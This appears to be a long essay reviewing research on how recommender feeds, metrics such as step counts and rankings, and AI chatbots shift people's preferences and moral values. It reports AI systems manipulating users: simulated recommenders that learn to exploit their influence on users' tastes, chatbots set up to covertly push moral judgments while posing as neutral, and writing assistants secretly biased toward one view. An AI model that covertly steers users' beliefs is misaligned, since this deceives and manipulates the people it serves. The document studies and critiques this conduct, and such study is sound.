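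Both research teams wrote the influence of recommendations into their simulated users, so the simulations show that a program can learn to exploit such an influence if it exists. They don't measure an effect on real users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstract. The teams also made opposite assumptions about psychology. In one simulation, news readers came to like what they saw, while in the other, partisans recoiled from it. The incentive appeared in both cases, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one particular theory of how people respond, although their response does affect how much it matters.

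### What happened when researchers changed what people saw

Telling people whether they will like a song can change how they rate it. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, played ten-second excerpts to thirty people who had already said which songs they liked. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted that the listener would like it or dislike it. A prediction of "dislike" lowered people's ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a prediction of "like" raised their ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Negative predictions had more effect when they came from a recommender that was usually right. Because listeners gave their ratings straight after each excerpt, the experiment is evidence about momentary judgments rather than lasting tastes, and some listeners may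 have adjusted their ratings without enjoying the song any more or less.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's ranking algorithm for some users. This had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, according to Andrea Costa's article for Bocconi University. The feed may still have influenced those attitudes earlier, since turning it off need not reverse changes that happened over years of use.

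In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). According to a summary by Nature Asia, 4,965 people took part. They answered surveys before and after, and the researchers used a browser extension to collect what appeared in their feeds. Because some participants had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

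*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that turning the algorithm on made people use the platform more and moved some of their opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

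Gauthier and colleagues trace this difference partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm gave more prominence to conservative posts and less to traditional news outlets. People who used the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Because a chronological feed draws on the accounts a person follows, the accounts people had followed under the algorithm could still affect what they saw without it.

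This plausibly explains the 2020 result, but other explanations are possible. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were different services with different content. The effect of turning the algorithm on was also measured in people who had been using a chronological feed, and they may not be typical. Still, the finding shows a gap in the averaging rule. The rule implies that people drift back once they stop following recommendations, but it doesn't account for a person changing her surroundings while she is under an influence. If the violinist has followed forty musicians who talk only about audience growth, she will still hear from them after the recommendations stop.

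The experiment measured behaviour, such as following accounts, and attitudes towards current issues. Its closest measure of values was self-reported partisanship, on which it found no detectable effect. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while deeper political identities take more than a few weeks to change. That may be so, but the result is equally consistent with the feed never changing those identities. It is also unclear whether the changes in attitude were basic preference changes. Someone who gives crime a higher priority after seven weeks of posts about crime may simply have come to believe that there is more of it.

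### Using what one would rather not use

The endorsement account is more plausible for wants that people openly reject. Brown reports an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

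These measurements of behaviour are also evidence about second-order desires. Someone who sets a limit that she cannot easily lift expects to want more time on her phone later, and she doesn't want that desire to determine what she does. This is very close to what Frankfurt meant by a second-order volition. Setting the limit is also better evidence than a complaint about scrolling, which requires no sacrifice. It is evidence whether her craving came from an algorithm, from boredom or from her friends, because on the endorsement account she can disown a want without knowing its history.

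The limits don't show that people disown everything they do on their phones, because people cut their screen time by about a sixth and kept the rest. Perhaps they were happy with what remained, or perhaps they found a stricter limit too unpleasant. Many probably objected to how much time they spent on their phones, not to wanting to use them at all. If the regretful violinist allowed herself ten minutes a day with her viewing figures, we couldn't easily tell whether she had accepted her interest in them or was only containing it.

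Brown argues that this sort of conflict follows from how recommenders work. He draws on Amartya Sen's point that a person's actions alone don't reveal her preferences. A smoker who lights a cigarette may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Similarly, someone may stop at a video for twelve seconds because she enjoys such videos, because it caught her eye although she thinks it a waste of time, because she hates it, or because her husband has started talking to her. The platform records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders that rely on such signals frustrate their users' second-order desires by design.

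"By design" seems too strong. The argument shows that these recommenders are insensitive to what people endorse, not that they work against it. The glad violinist watches the cellist's clips and approves of watching them, so a feed that follows her clicks also gives her what she endorses. The problem arises when a person's attention is held by things she doesn't want to spend it on. How often that happens is an empirical question, but the popularity of the phone limits suggests that it is common. The scoring formula's penalties for clickbait and low-quality news may help a little, but they reflect the platform's view of quality rather than the user's.

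Other influences target moments when a person's judgment is weak. Brown takes the example of a leaked Facebook strategy document from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. The document claimed that the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser could use this information to reach them at those moments. A teenager who buys a face cream in that state may later disown the purchase, but the platform will already have recorded it as a success.

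A time limit doesn't help someone who objects to the platform rather than to her own wish to use it. Suppose the violinist's colleagues arrange all their concerts through the platform. She doesn't crave it, but she would log in even after careful thought, because otherwise she would lose work. Given where her colleagues are, she wants to be moved by her wish to log in, but she isn't glad that the platform exists and would prefer that nobody used it. Her use is evidence only of the first attitude, and a survey that covered only that attitude would count her as a satisfied user.

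### What a feed can teach someone about herself

Brown also thinks recommenders can help people be authentic. He says authenticity requires self-understanding as well as acting on second-order desires, because a person cannot act on desires she has not yet identified or formed. He imagines a lawyer who went into law to please her parents. She doesn't discover that she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. A recommendation can prompt the same kind of question.

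His main example is Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His attraction to men has never played much part in his life. He notices a lot of content aimed at LGBTQ+ people in his feed, concludes that he must behave like them online, and comes to want to explore that side of himself. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic".

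The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms answer questions about one's own mind, because what a person believes and wants is partly up to her to decide. Brown replies that Hao and House took the recommendations as a reason to ask themselves a question, and then answered it themselves rather than simply accepting the algorithm's answer. Brown seems right about both of them. Hao already knew that he was bisexual, so his feed can hardly have made him so.

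It is less reassuring about the violinist. If she notices that her feed is full of advice on building an audience, she may conclude that she always wanted one. But under the averaging rule, three rounds of such clips could have produced much of the interest she believes she had all along. A recommendation that prompts her to think about what she wants may also have affected what she wants.

People can also misread why a feed shows them something. Brown's example is Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and regards herself as progressive. Her feed keeps showing her content for conservative Muslim women, so she infers that she still behaves like one and distances herself from her relatives. But the reason may be that she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain whether "users like you" means people who behave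 like the user or people who live nearby.

Brown also wants users to have more control over their feeds, but he sees that this could hinder self-discovery. If House had told Spotify exactly what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have come across the playlist. Control helps people get what they endorse now, but some would have come to endorse something else after an encounter they did not ask for. He thinks careful design can reduce this conflict. Design is unlikely to remove it, since the same openness to unrequested material that helped House also exposes people to clips like those that changed the violinist.

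### Users who hold back

People can also respond by ignoring some of what a platform recommends. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh built their averaging rule to study users who do this deliberately. The violinist might decide to tolerate a change of 0.2 from her original taste. She checks at regular intervals how far her taste has moved, and if the change exceeds 0.2, she watches less during the next period. In the model, her taste eventually stays within the limit. If she watched everything, it would move by 0.75. If she cut down steadily regardless of how far her taste had moved, she would eventually stop watching and her taste would return to where it began.

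Holding back has a cost, because she misses clips that she would have enjoyed. The model therefore scores each policy as

λ × (average enjoyment) − (1 − λ) × (distance from original taste),

where λ is the weight she gives to enjoyment. Suppose that watching everything brings an average enjoyment of 0.6 and a change of 0.75, while holding back brings 0.2 and a change of 0.1. If λ is 0.5, watching everything scores −0.075 and holding back scores 0.05. If λ is 0.8, the scores are 0.33 and 0.14, and she does better to watch everything.

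The formula treats every move away from her original taste as a loss. That suits the regretful violinist, who would like her old taste back. The glad violinist would reject it, because she thinks her taste has improved and would not want to pay for protection against that. The policy also requires the user to remember what she used to want and to notice how far she has moved, which may be hard after a gradual change.

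*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds friends to the model. The user reduces her chance of clicking each time her opinion has moved too far. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are both far enough from her original view, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero, and the platform stops affecting her directly. But her friends keep watching what it recommends and keep influencing her, so it still affects her through them.

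Other users may want to change what the platform shows them without leaving it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side decides how long she stays. The platform's software selects for long stays. Suppose a masterclass is worth 10 to the violinist and keeps her watching for ten minutes, while one of the cellist's clips is worth only 8 but keeps her watching for twenty. The platform gains from showing the cellist's clips unless the violinist opens them less than half the time.

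Refusing them means giving up something worth 8 now to get something worth 10 later. If she values each step at a fraction γ of the one before, refusing is worthwhile only when γ × 10 is greater than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than five steps. If the cellist's clips were worth 9 to her, it would have to be longer than ten. The closer the tempting option is in value to the better one, the further ahead she has to look for resisting it to be worthwhile. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps watching, and the platform keeps showing her the same thing. These thresholds apply when other users' habits push the platform strongly towards the tempting clips. When that push is weaker, she can steer the platform with less foresight.

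A button for showing disinterest can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If that nuisance is set at 1 for the violinist, the horizon she needs falls from five steps to 3.5, because she can signal what she wants while refusing the cellist's clips less often. But the button only helps if people press it, and Brown cites a review by Jonathan Stray and colleagues which found that many users see little point in the controls they already have.

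Shirali also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them. The regretful violinist may well know this, and her difficulty is acting on it. The steered violinist would also press the button, but to ask for more of the cellist.

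## How scores and new practices change what people value

People who buy step counters usually hope the device will make them want to walk more, whereas people who set limits on their phones are trying to hold back a want they dislike. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps and display the total as a score. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

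### How a measure takes over

Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, calls this value capture. A person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting, often an institution, that presents her with an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or numerical one. She adopts that version unmodified, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. One of his examples, much like the violinist's case, is a person who joins Twitter to meet people and have fun, and ends up caring more about her likes, retweets and followers.

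Most uses of a measure are not value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a step count because it is easy to follow, and after a few months ask whether she feels any better. If she would drop the target on finding she didn't, she is still guided by her richer idea of health. It also isn't value capture when people take a value from others and then adapt it. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, but over the years he came to love the music in his own way.

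Nguyen's evidence comes mainly from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so their administrators had reason to chase a higher rank whatever they valued. Some students also had a practical reason to care about rank, since employers look at it. But Espeland and Sauder read applicants' online discussions and concluded that most seemed to care about rank for its own sake. If so, this was a basic preference change, although students who write as if only rank mattered may be assuming, without saying so, that employers care about it.

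Many of these applicants had no settled view of legal education for the rankings to replace. Nguyen counts such cases as capture too, because the applicants relied on the ranking instead of working out a view. He also describes a less visible kind, which he calls application capture. A scholar might say throughout his career that he cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of his articles by its citations and the journal's prestige. Similarly, the violinist may sincerely say that what matters is playing well but use her viewing figures to judge whether she has, so a questionnaire about her values would show no change.

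Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) opens with his own experience of philosophy journal rankings. As 99% Invisible recounts it, his colleagues talked in terms of the rankings, and he came to assume that success meant climbing them, though nobody had told him to care about them. He grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left the profession. He recovered by ignoring the rankings and following his curiosity.

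In the book, Nguyen also asks why scores can be so enjoyable in games and so deadening elsewhere. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Score*, he argues that scoring in games helps players solve problems creatively, whereas institutional scoring distorts values. His earlier paper suggests that part of the attraction is that people in a game know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it. A metric brings some of that relief into ordinary life, where success is usually harder to recognise. Metrics also make people easy to understand, since a follower count needs less explaining than a love of slow movements. In *Objectivity Laundering*, Nguyen adds that metrics look so objective that people may not realise they had a choice about what to aim for.

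### Why approval doesn't rule out capture

The endorsement account deals easily with compulsive phone use because the person herself objects to it. But someone whose values have been captured often has no objection, even though her values have become simpler. Nguyen says that she may be wholehearted, like a capitalist who is "all-in for money", and may identify fully with her work.

This is awkward for Frankfurt's later theory, which relies on the absence of inner conflict. A person can reach that state by settling a conflict or by forgetting one side of it. If John no longer cares about opera, nothing in him opposes his wish to keep walking. Watson's theory has a similar problem. Once John judges an evening by how many steps he took, he will be moved to do what he thinks is worth doing.

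The endorsement account can more easily explain what is wrong with application capture, because the scholar still endorses the pursuit of truth. If a friend pointed out that he had chosen a dull topic for its citations, he might be dismayed, which would show that the citation count had been guiding him against his own values. But he has to notice the conflict first, and there would be no conflict if he had come to care only about citations.

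Nguyen doesn't argue that captured values are inauthentic. He warns against treating the problem as a struggle between a free spirit and social conformity, since people get most of their values from others anyway. An earlier draft of his paper argued that capture violates autonomy. He came to think that this argument failed in light of feminist philosophers' work on how far self-government depends on social relationships, and he is now undecided about it. The paper's abstract still describes deliberation about one's values as a core process of autonomy, but his argument against handing over that deliberation is based on the consequences of doing so.

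### What the captured person loses

That case draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value by trying out goals and seeing how their lives go. Interest and enjoyment suggest that a goal fits, while boredom and dread suggest that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of advancing up a scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to move as delicately as he could, and he came home from climbing trips happy. Some climbers do flourish by pursuing difficulty, but his point is that he could find out that he didn't and change his goal.

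A person who adopts a metric as it stands makes no such adjustments. Often she can't, because a Fitbit's owner, for example, has no say in how it counts steps. Nguyen compares her to someone clicking "agree" on a software licence. She consents, but she can only accept or reject the whole package. The drawback is that a standard product fits a particular person poorly, and her consent doesn't change that.

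Nguyen thinks that large institutions need measures that resist this kind of tailoring, which limits how much their metrics can be improved. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant office can keep accounts in acres, but acreage does not show how many people the land will feed. Similarly, a platform can compare millions of musicians by their viewing figures because those figures leave out what each musician was trying to do.

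If Nguyen is right, adopting the platform's measure could leave the violinist worse off even if she endorses it completely. Her wish for an audience could still be her own. Not everyone loses by adopting a metric, since the standard version will suit a few people. But they still run a risk if they stop checking whether it suits them, because a goal that suits someone at twenty may not suit her at forty.

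### Adopting a measure on purpose

People have good reasons for using such measures. Many buy a Fitbit or use the language app Duolingo because they know points will motivate them. Jane McGonigal, a writer on games, argues that turning a monotonous task into a game is good because it makes the task fun. Someone who has failed for years to exercise might reasonably say that her Fitbit gives her more control over her life. In Frankfurt's terms, she wanted to be moved by a desire to walk, and now she is.

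Nguyen accepts all this. He says that value capture isn't always wrong, but that people see its benefits more clearly than its costs. Their prior endorsement may also cover less than it seems to. He has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal. If Shelley bought hers to walk more, she agreed to the walking, but she probably didn't agree to stop seeing her friends at dinner.

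The case for clear measures is even stronger when many people have to act together. Nguyen thinks that precise common targets may well be worth their drawbacks for raising vaccination rates or cutting carbon emissions. But people can neglect other things they value even when they set the target themselves. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, humanities staff agreed to seek 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to hire for creativity, but nobody could track that over the years, so it was left out. He calls this value swamping. He admits that one cannot quite say the resulting values are not the staff's own, because they took part and approved of the outcome.

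Nguyen's remedy is to use large-scale targets only within the projects that need them, much as a federal country leaves some laws to its towns. A department could then report its numbers without using them to judge colleagues. This seems sensible, but it's hard to report a number every month without starting to care about it. Near the end of *The Score*, Nguyen says of whether people can stop playing somebody else's game, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin 2026, *Book Review*).

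### How a society revises its values

A captured person adopts a standard that others have fixed. Van de Poel and Kudina explain how technology can also help change the standards that a whole society shares. Following John Dewey, they distinguish people's immediate reactions to a situation, the judgments people reach after inquiry, and the general values people carry from one situation to the next. A new technology can put people in what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, where something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what the problem is. People then apply the values they already have, which sometimes don't fit the new situation.

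In *value dynamism*, people reinterpret an existing value to fit a particular case. In 2013 Google introduced Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection, and presented privacy as the wearer's control over her own data. This control didn't protect the people around her, who couldn't tell whether she was filming them in a cinema or a gym locker room. They began to talk about other aspects of privacy, such as the courtesy strangers show by not watching each other closely. They still valued privacy but now expected it to cover more than control of information.

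Van de Poel and Kudina use the term *value adaptation* for cases where a new interpretation spreads to other situations and changes the general value. Their example is the right to be forgotten. Early internet enthusiasts prized the internet's ability to keep everything. Then a teacher lost a job over an old Facebook photograph that showed alcohol, and people with old convictions found that these still came up first in a search. After many such cases, Europe introduced a right in 2014 to demand the removal of material that misrepresents a person. The idea had a precedent in British law, which had allowed people to leave some convictions behind since 1974. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that one could classify the example differently.

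*Value emergence* occurs when people develop a new value because their existing ones give too little guidance. For example, the term "sustainability" dates from 1713, when a German writer on forestry used it for a distant forerunner of the modern idea. It became a general standard only after pesticides, nuclear accidents and other disasters had shaken people's faith in technical progress, and after a United Nations commission took it up in 1987. People needed a new value because neither efficiency nor safety alone was enough to work out how to pursue development without using up what later generations would need.

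In all three processes, people adjust their values based on experience, which Nguyen thinks a captured person fails to do. But a society can adjust its values this way without every member taking part. Someone who went to school in the 2000s probably learned about sustainability as a ready-made value, much as others learn about law-school rankings.

### Costs, duties and uneven change

New technology can also change moral practice by altering what it costs to act on a value. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, give the example of contraception, which by some estimates cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. Suppose an unmarried woman values a year of a sexual relationship at 10 and an unwanted pregnancy at −20. Without contraception the relationship comes to

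10 − 0.85 × 20 = −7,

and with it to

10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9.

With these invented utilities, her decision changes but her values don't, as when the violinist heard the rumour about the chamber group. Values change later, if at all, when enough people act differently and stop thinking the behaviour shameful. Danaher and Sætra say this happened with sex outside marriage. They also describe how technology can make things harder. If fakes and misinformation make the truth harder to find online, some people may settle for reassurance or a sense of belonging, while others may value the truth more because finding it takes such effort.

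Technology can also create new duties. Washing machines made laundry easier, but some historians argue that people then expected cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. Email similarly led many employers to expect quick replies. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that how people describe a new possibility matters too. Mechanical ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, but their moral implications became clear only as the concept of brain death developed.

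Nickel (2025) argues in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* that the people in such histories often adopt a new value without giving up an old one. He imagines Jones, a Californian teenager in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to value open access and playful, anonymous company. Jones had no earlier values about life online to abandon.

Different groups may also change in different ways. Nickel points out that many Black Americans encountered the contraceptive pill alongside forced sterilisation and the stigmatising of Black families for having children, only a few generations after slavery had denied Black people control over reproduction. Their values changed too, but from a different starting point and in a different direction than in the usual story, in which chastity gave way to sexual freedom. Nickel presents these patterns as hypotheses for historians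 to test, but they already show that an average shift in a society's values may describe very few of its members.

### Endorsement when everyone's standards move

Suppose conservatories began to admit students by audience size, teachers praised pupils for drawing large audiences, and musicians the violinist's age came to see an unwatched performance as a failed one. She would probably approve of her interest in viewers, but almost anyone in her position would, so her approval would reveal little about her in particular. The people who might have made her doubt that interest would have changed their minds too.

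She could still compare the new standard with other things she cares about. If chasing an audience left her too tired to enjoy playing with friends, she would have a reason to question the standard that didn't depend on what other musicians thought. Older recordings, or a group of players who had kept different standards, might help her see an alternative. Endorsing a shared value can therefore mean still accepting it after considering her other values and her experience of living by it, but it can't mean approving of it from a standpoint free of social influence, since, as Copp argued, nobody has one.

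A person can also endorse complying with a shared standard without endorsing the standard itself. The musician, for example, logs in only because her colleagues arrange their concerts on the platform. Similarly, an employee who answers email at night because others expect it can't change that expectation by changing what she wants. Some countries have made it illegal for employers to expect replies outside working hours, which lets people act together on an objection that none of them could act on alone.

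Often, though, people have no objection and don't notice the change. Nickel discusses the philosopher Pleasants, who grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and absorbed many racist and homophobic attitudes. Pleasants later found that he no longer held them, but he couldn't remember giving them up. It would be strange to call his present attitudes less his own because they changed along with everybody else's. Yet Nickel thinks people whose views grow more extreme on social media often don't notice either, and presumably many are just as content with the result. If only present endorsement matters, the two changes are equally authentic. Anyone who wants to treat them differently must appeal to how they came about, or to the belief that only one was an improvement.

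## How conversation with AI changes values and moral judgments

Suppose the violinist asks an AI chatbot whether to leave her quartet and build a solo following online. The chatbot might argue that she should leave. It might decline to advise her but write more about her career than about her three colleagues. Or it might help her write to her colleagues, and she might keep some of its phrases because they sound like what she meant to say. Researchers have tested all three kinds of influence on people, but they measured quite different outcomes, and changing someone's opinion about one decision is much less than changing their values.

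### Chatbots that set out to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

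In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and covertly tried to change the rating the participant had given it. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and it picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. Its instructions were to present itself as neutral and never to say which way it was pushing. To make someone more lenient, it asked about things such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under and whether the harm could be undone. To make someone stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

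When the chatbot pushed for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44. When it pushed the same people to be more lenient, their average fell from 7.49 to 7.10. Two weeks later, when 47 of the 53 participants rated the acts again, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97, respectively. The figures for stricter judgments come from only 26 people, because the others had not given low enough ratings for the chatbot to raise. Ratings after the unrelated chats stayed near 5.4 throughout.

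These averages are a better guide than the paper's effect sizes, which are inconsistent. The largest effect at two weeks is 2.07 standard deviations in the summary but 2.27 in the results section. The paper also says the chatbot's influence grew over the two weeks, but the ratings straight after the conversation did not differ significantly from those at the follow-up.

The starting rating determined the direction of the push, so the ratings might have moved that way through regression to the mean, without any persuasion. Someone who rates an act 8 on an irritable morning will probably rate it a little lower next time, and someone who rates it 2 will probably go a little higher. Averaging all the ratings from the unrelated chats doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise will cancel out.

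Teng and colleagues therefore split the ratings from the unrelated chats into those that began above 5 and those that began below 5, and compared each group with the matching ratings from the persuasive chats. Only the ratings from the persuasive chats changed within the session, which is good evidence that those chats had an immediate effect.

It is less clear how much of the effect remained after two weeks. By then, the high ratings in the control group, which had chatted about unrelated topics, had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered had barely changed. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the chatbot may partly have brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. The paper does not report the comparison that would test this, between the total change from first rating to last in the persuaded group and in its matching control group.

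A moral discussion also makes participants think about the act they are rating, which a chat about pets does not. Perhaps anyone who thinks about an act for five minutes rates it less extremely afterwards. The chatbot nearly always argued against the side of the scale a participant had chosen, so persuasion would have moved ratings in the same direction, and the experiment can't distinguish the two effects.

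Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided both problems. They randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and the other from consequences for everyone's well-being. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 again on their own. Both groups discussed the same dilemmas, and participants' starting opinions did not affect which way their chatbot argued.

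The researchers measured the two kinds of moral reasoning separately, because a person may reject a harmful act either for breaking a rule or for doing more harm than good. Let U be the probability that she judges by consequences, and D the probability that she follows the rule against harm when she does not. Then

P(rejects harm that does no overall good) = U + (1 − U) × D,

P(rejects harm that does more good than harm) = (1 − U) × D.

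Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. Suppose the violinist rejects 80% of the harmful acts that do no overall good and 40% of those that do. Then U is 0.4 and D is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If she rejects 90% and 50% after talking to the chatbot, U stays at 0.4 but D rises to about 0.83, which means she has become more attached to the rule without caring any less about consequences.

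Lyu and colleagues found this pattern. The rule-based chatbot raised people's attachment to rules (D) and left their attention to consequences (U) about the same, and the other chatbot did the reverse. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in D and 0.98 in U. Two weeks later, they differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

The paper's summary describes this as "only slight decay", which seems an understatement, since the first difference had shrunk by about two-fifths. The summary also suggests that participants had deeply internalised the principles, but they had argued through these same 20 dilemmas with a chatbot, so some may have remembered what they concluded. In a second experiment, the shifts reportedly carried over to judgments about contested social policies, which is harder to explain by memory of the dilemmas.

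Even so, people can change a verdict without changing their values. A participant who comes to think that hitting a student's hand is less bad because the harm is brief and the teacher was exhausted may be applying the values she always had to facts she had overlooked, like the violinist who began filming because she had heard that a chamber group recruits online. The punishment ratings in Hong Kong also suggest a narrow effect. The push towards leniency did not significantly change them, and the push towards strictness changed them significantly only at the follow-up. The Cambridge-led experiment comes closer to measuring values, because it tested a way of judging that applies across many cases.

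Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the influence. They infer this from the fact that participants found the persuasive chatbot and the one that talked about pets about equally likable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. The researchers would have better evidence if they had asked participants whether the chatbot was trying to change their minds, and in which direction.

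### Chatbots that leave the decision to the user

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a chatbot affects people's values even if it only sets out the considerations and refuses to take sides. Many people would feel safer with such a chatbot. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise strangers who had described real dilemmas online. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying with a partner who preferred the city they lived in. Another, aged 23, had signed a lease two hours away from his struggling family and a younger sibling who depended on his care.

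Each participant worked through three dilemmas, the first and third without help from AI. For the second, 150 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had told all three systems to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values, recommend a course of action or settle the matter. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

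After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It describes people who care about various things, and the respondent says how much each of them is like her, from 1 to 6. Seven of the items concerned personal interests, such as achievement, status and independence, and ten concerned other people and society, such as loyalty, tradition and fairness. The main score was

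personal focus = (average of the seven personal items) − (average of the ten social items).

Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal items and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4, roughly where the groups began. If she then rates three of the seven personal items one point higher, her score rises by 3/7, or about 0.43.

Talking to a chatbot moved participants' values further towards personal focus than reading a fixed text did, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Most of the shift came from a greater emphasis on achievement and power. Participants did not report caring much less about others, so it would be misleading to say that the conversations made them selfish.

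After the third dilemma, the chatbot groups no longer differed significantly from the others. Their scores had fallen by between 0.20 and 0.27 points, while the score of the group that had read the fixed text had risen by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group's change. The third dilemma was new, so it is unclear whether the shift wore off within minutes or was tied to the dilemma that people had discussed. If it was tied to that dilemma, it might have reappeared if they had gone back to it.

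Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots influenced people by making some considerations more prominent than others. Any short answer to "What is worth weighing here?" must put some things first and leave others out. The researchers connect the direction of the shift with earlier audits, which found that commercial AI systems tend to express values typical of Western, educated and wealthy societies. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that when two people discuss someone's decision, they naturally talk about what that person wants, which might favour personal interests whoever is talking. Comparing the chatbots with human discussion partners would help to decide between these explanations.

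The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbots' choice of topics from that of the effort of conversation. People who talked to a chatbot spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, and they had to put their thoughts into words. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can change people's values without giving advice. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how far their views moved, so they could not have protected themselves by watching out for a chatbot they disliked or distrusted.

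### Writing with a biased assistant

The violinist who lets a chatbot help with her letter may adopt its words as well as its choice of topics. Rahman and colleagues found some evidence of such borrowing. Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's about the same dilemma with the same system. But participants who borrowed more did not reliably shift their values more, so the borrowing may not have caused the shift.

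Experiments with writing assistants test this influence more directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favour one side. It ran on GPT-3, now a very old model.

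People with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and people with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post were still affected, so the effect did not come only from people accepting suggestions to finish quickly.

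In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shift in attitude was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. Jakesch and colleagues also had no reliable measure of participants' earlier opinions. They asked about these only at the end, to avoid committing people to a position, and by then the assistant had affected those answers too.

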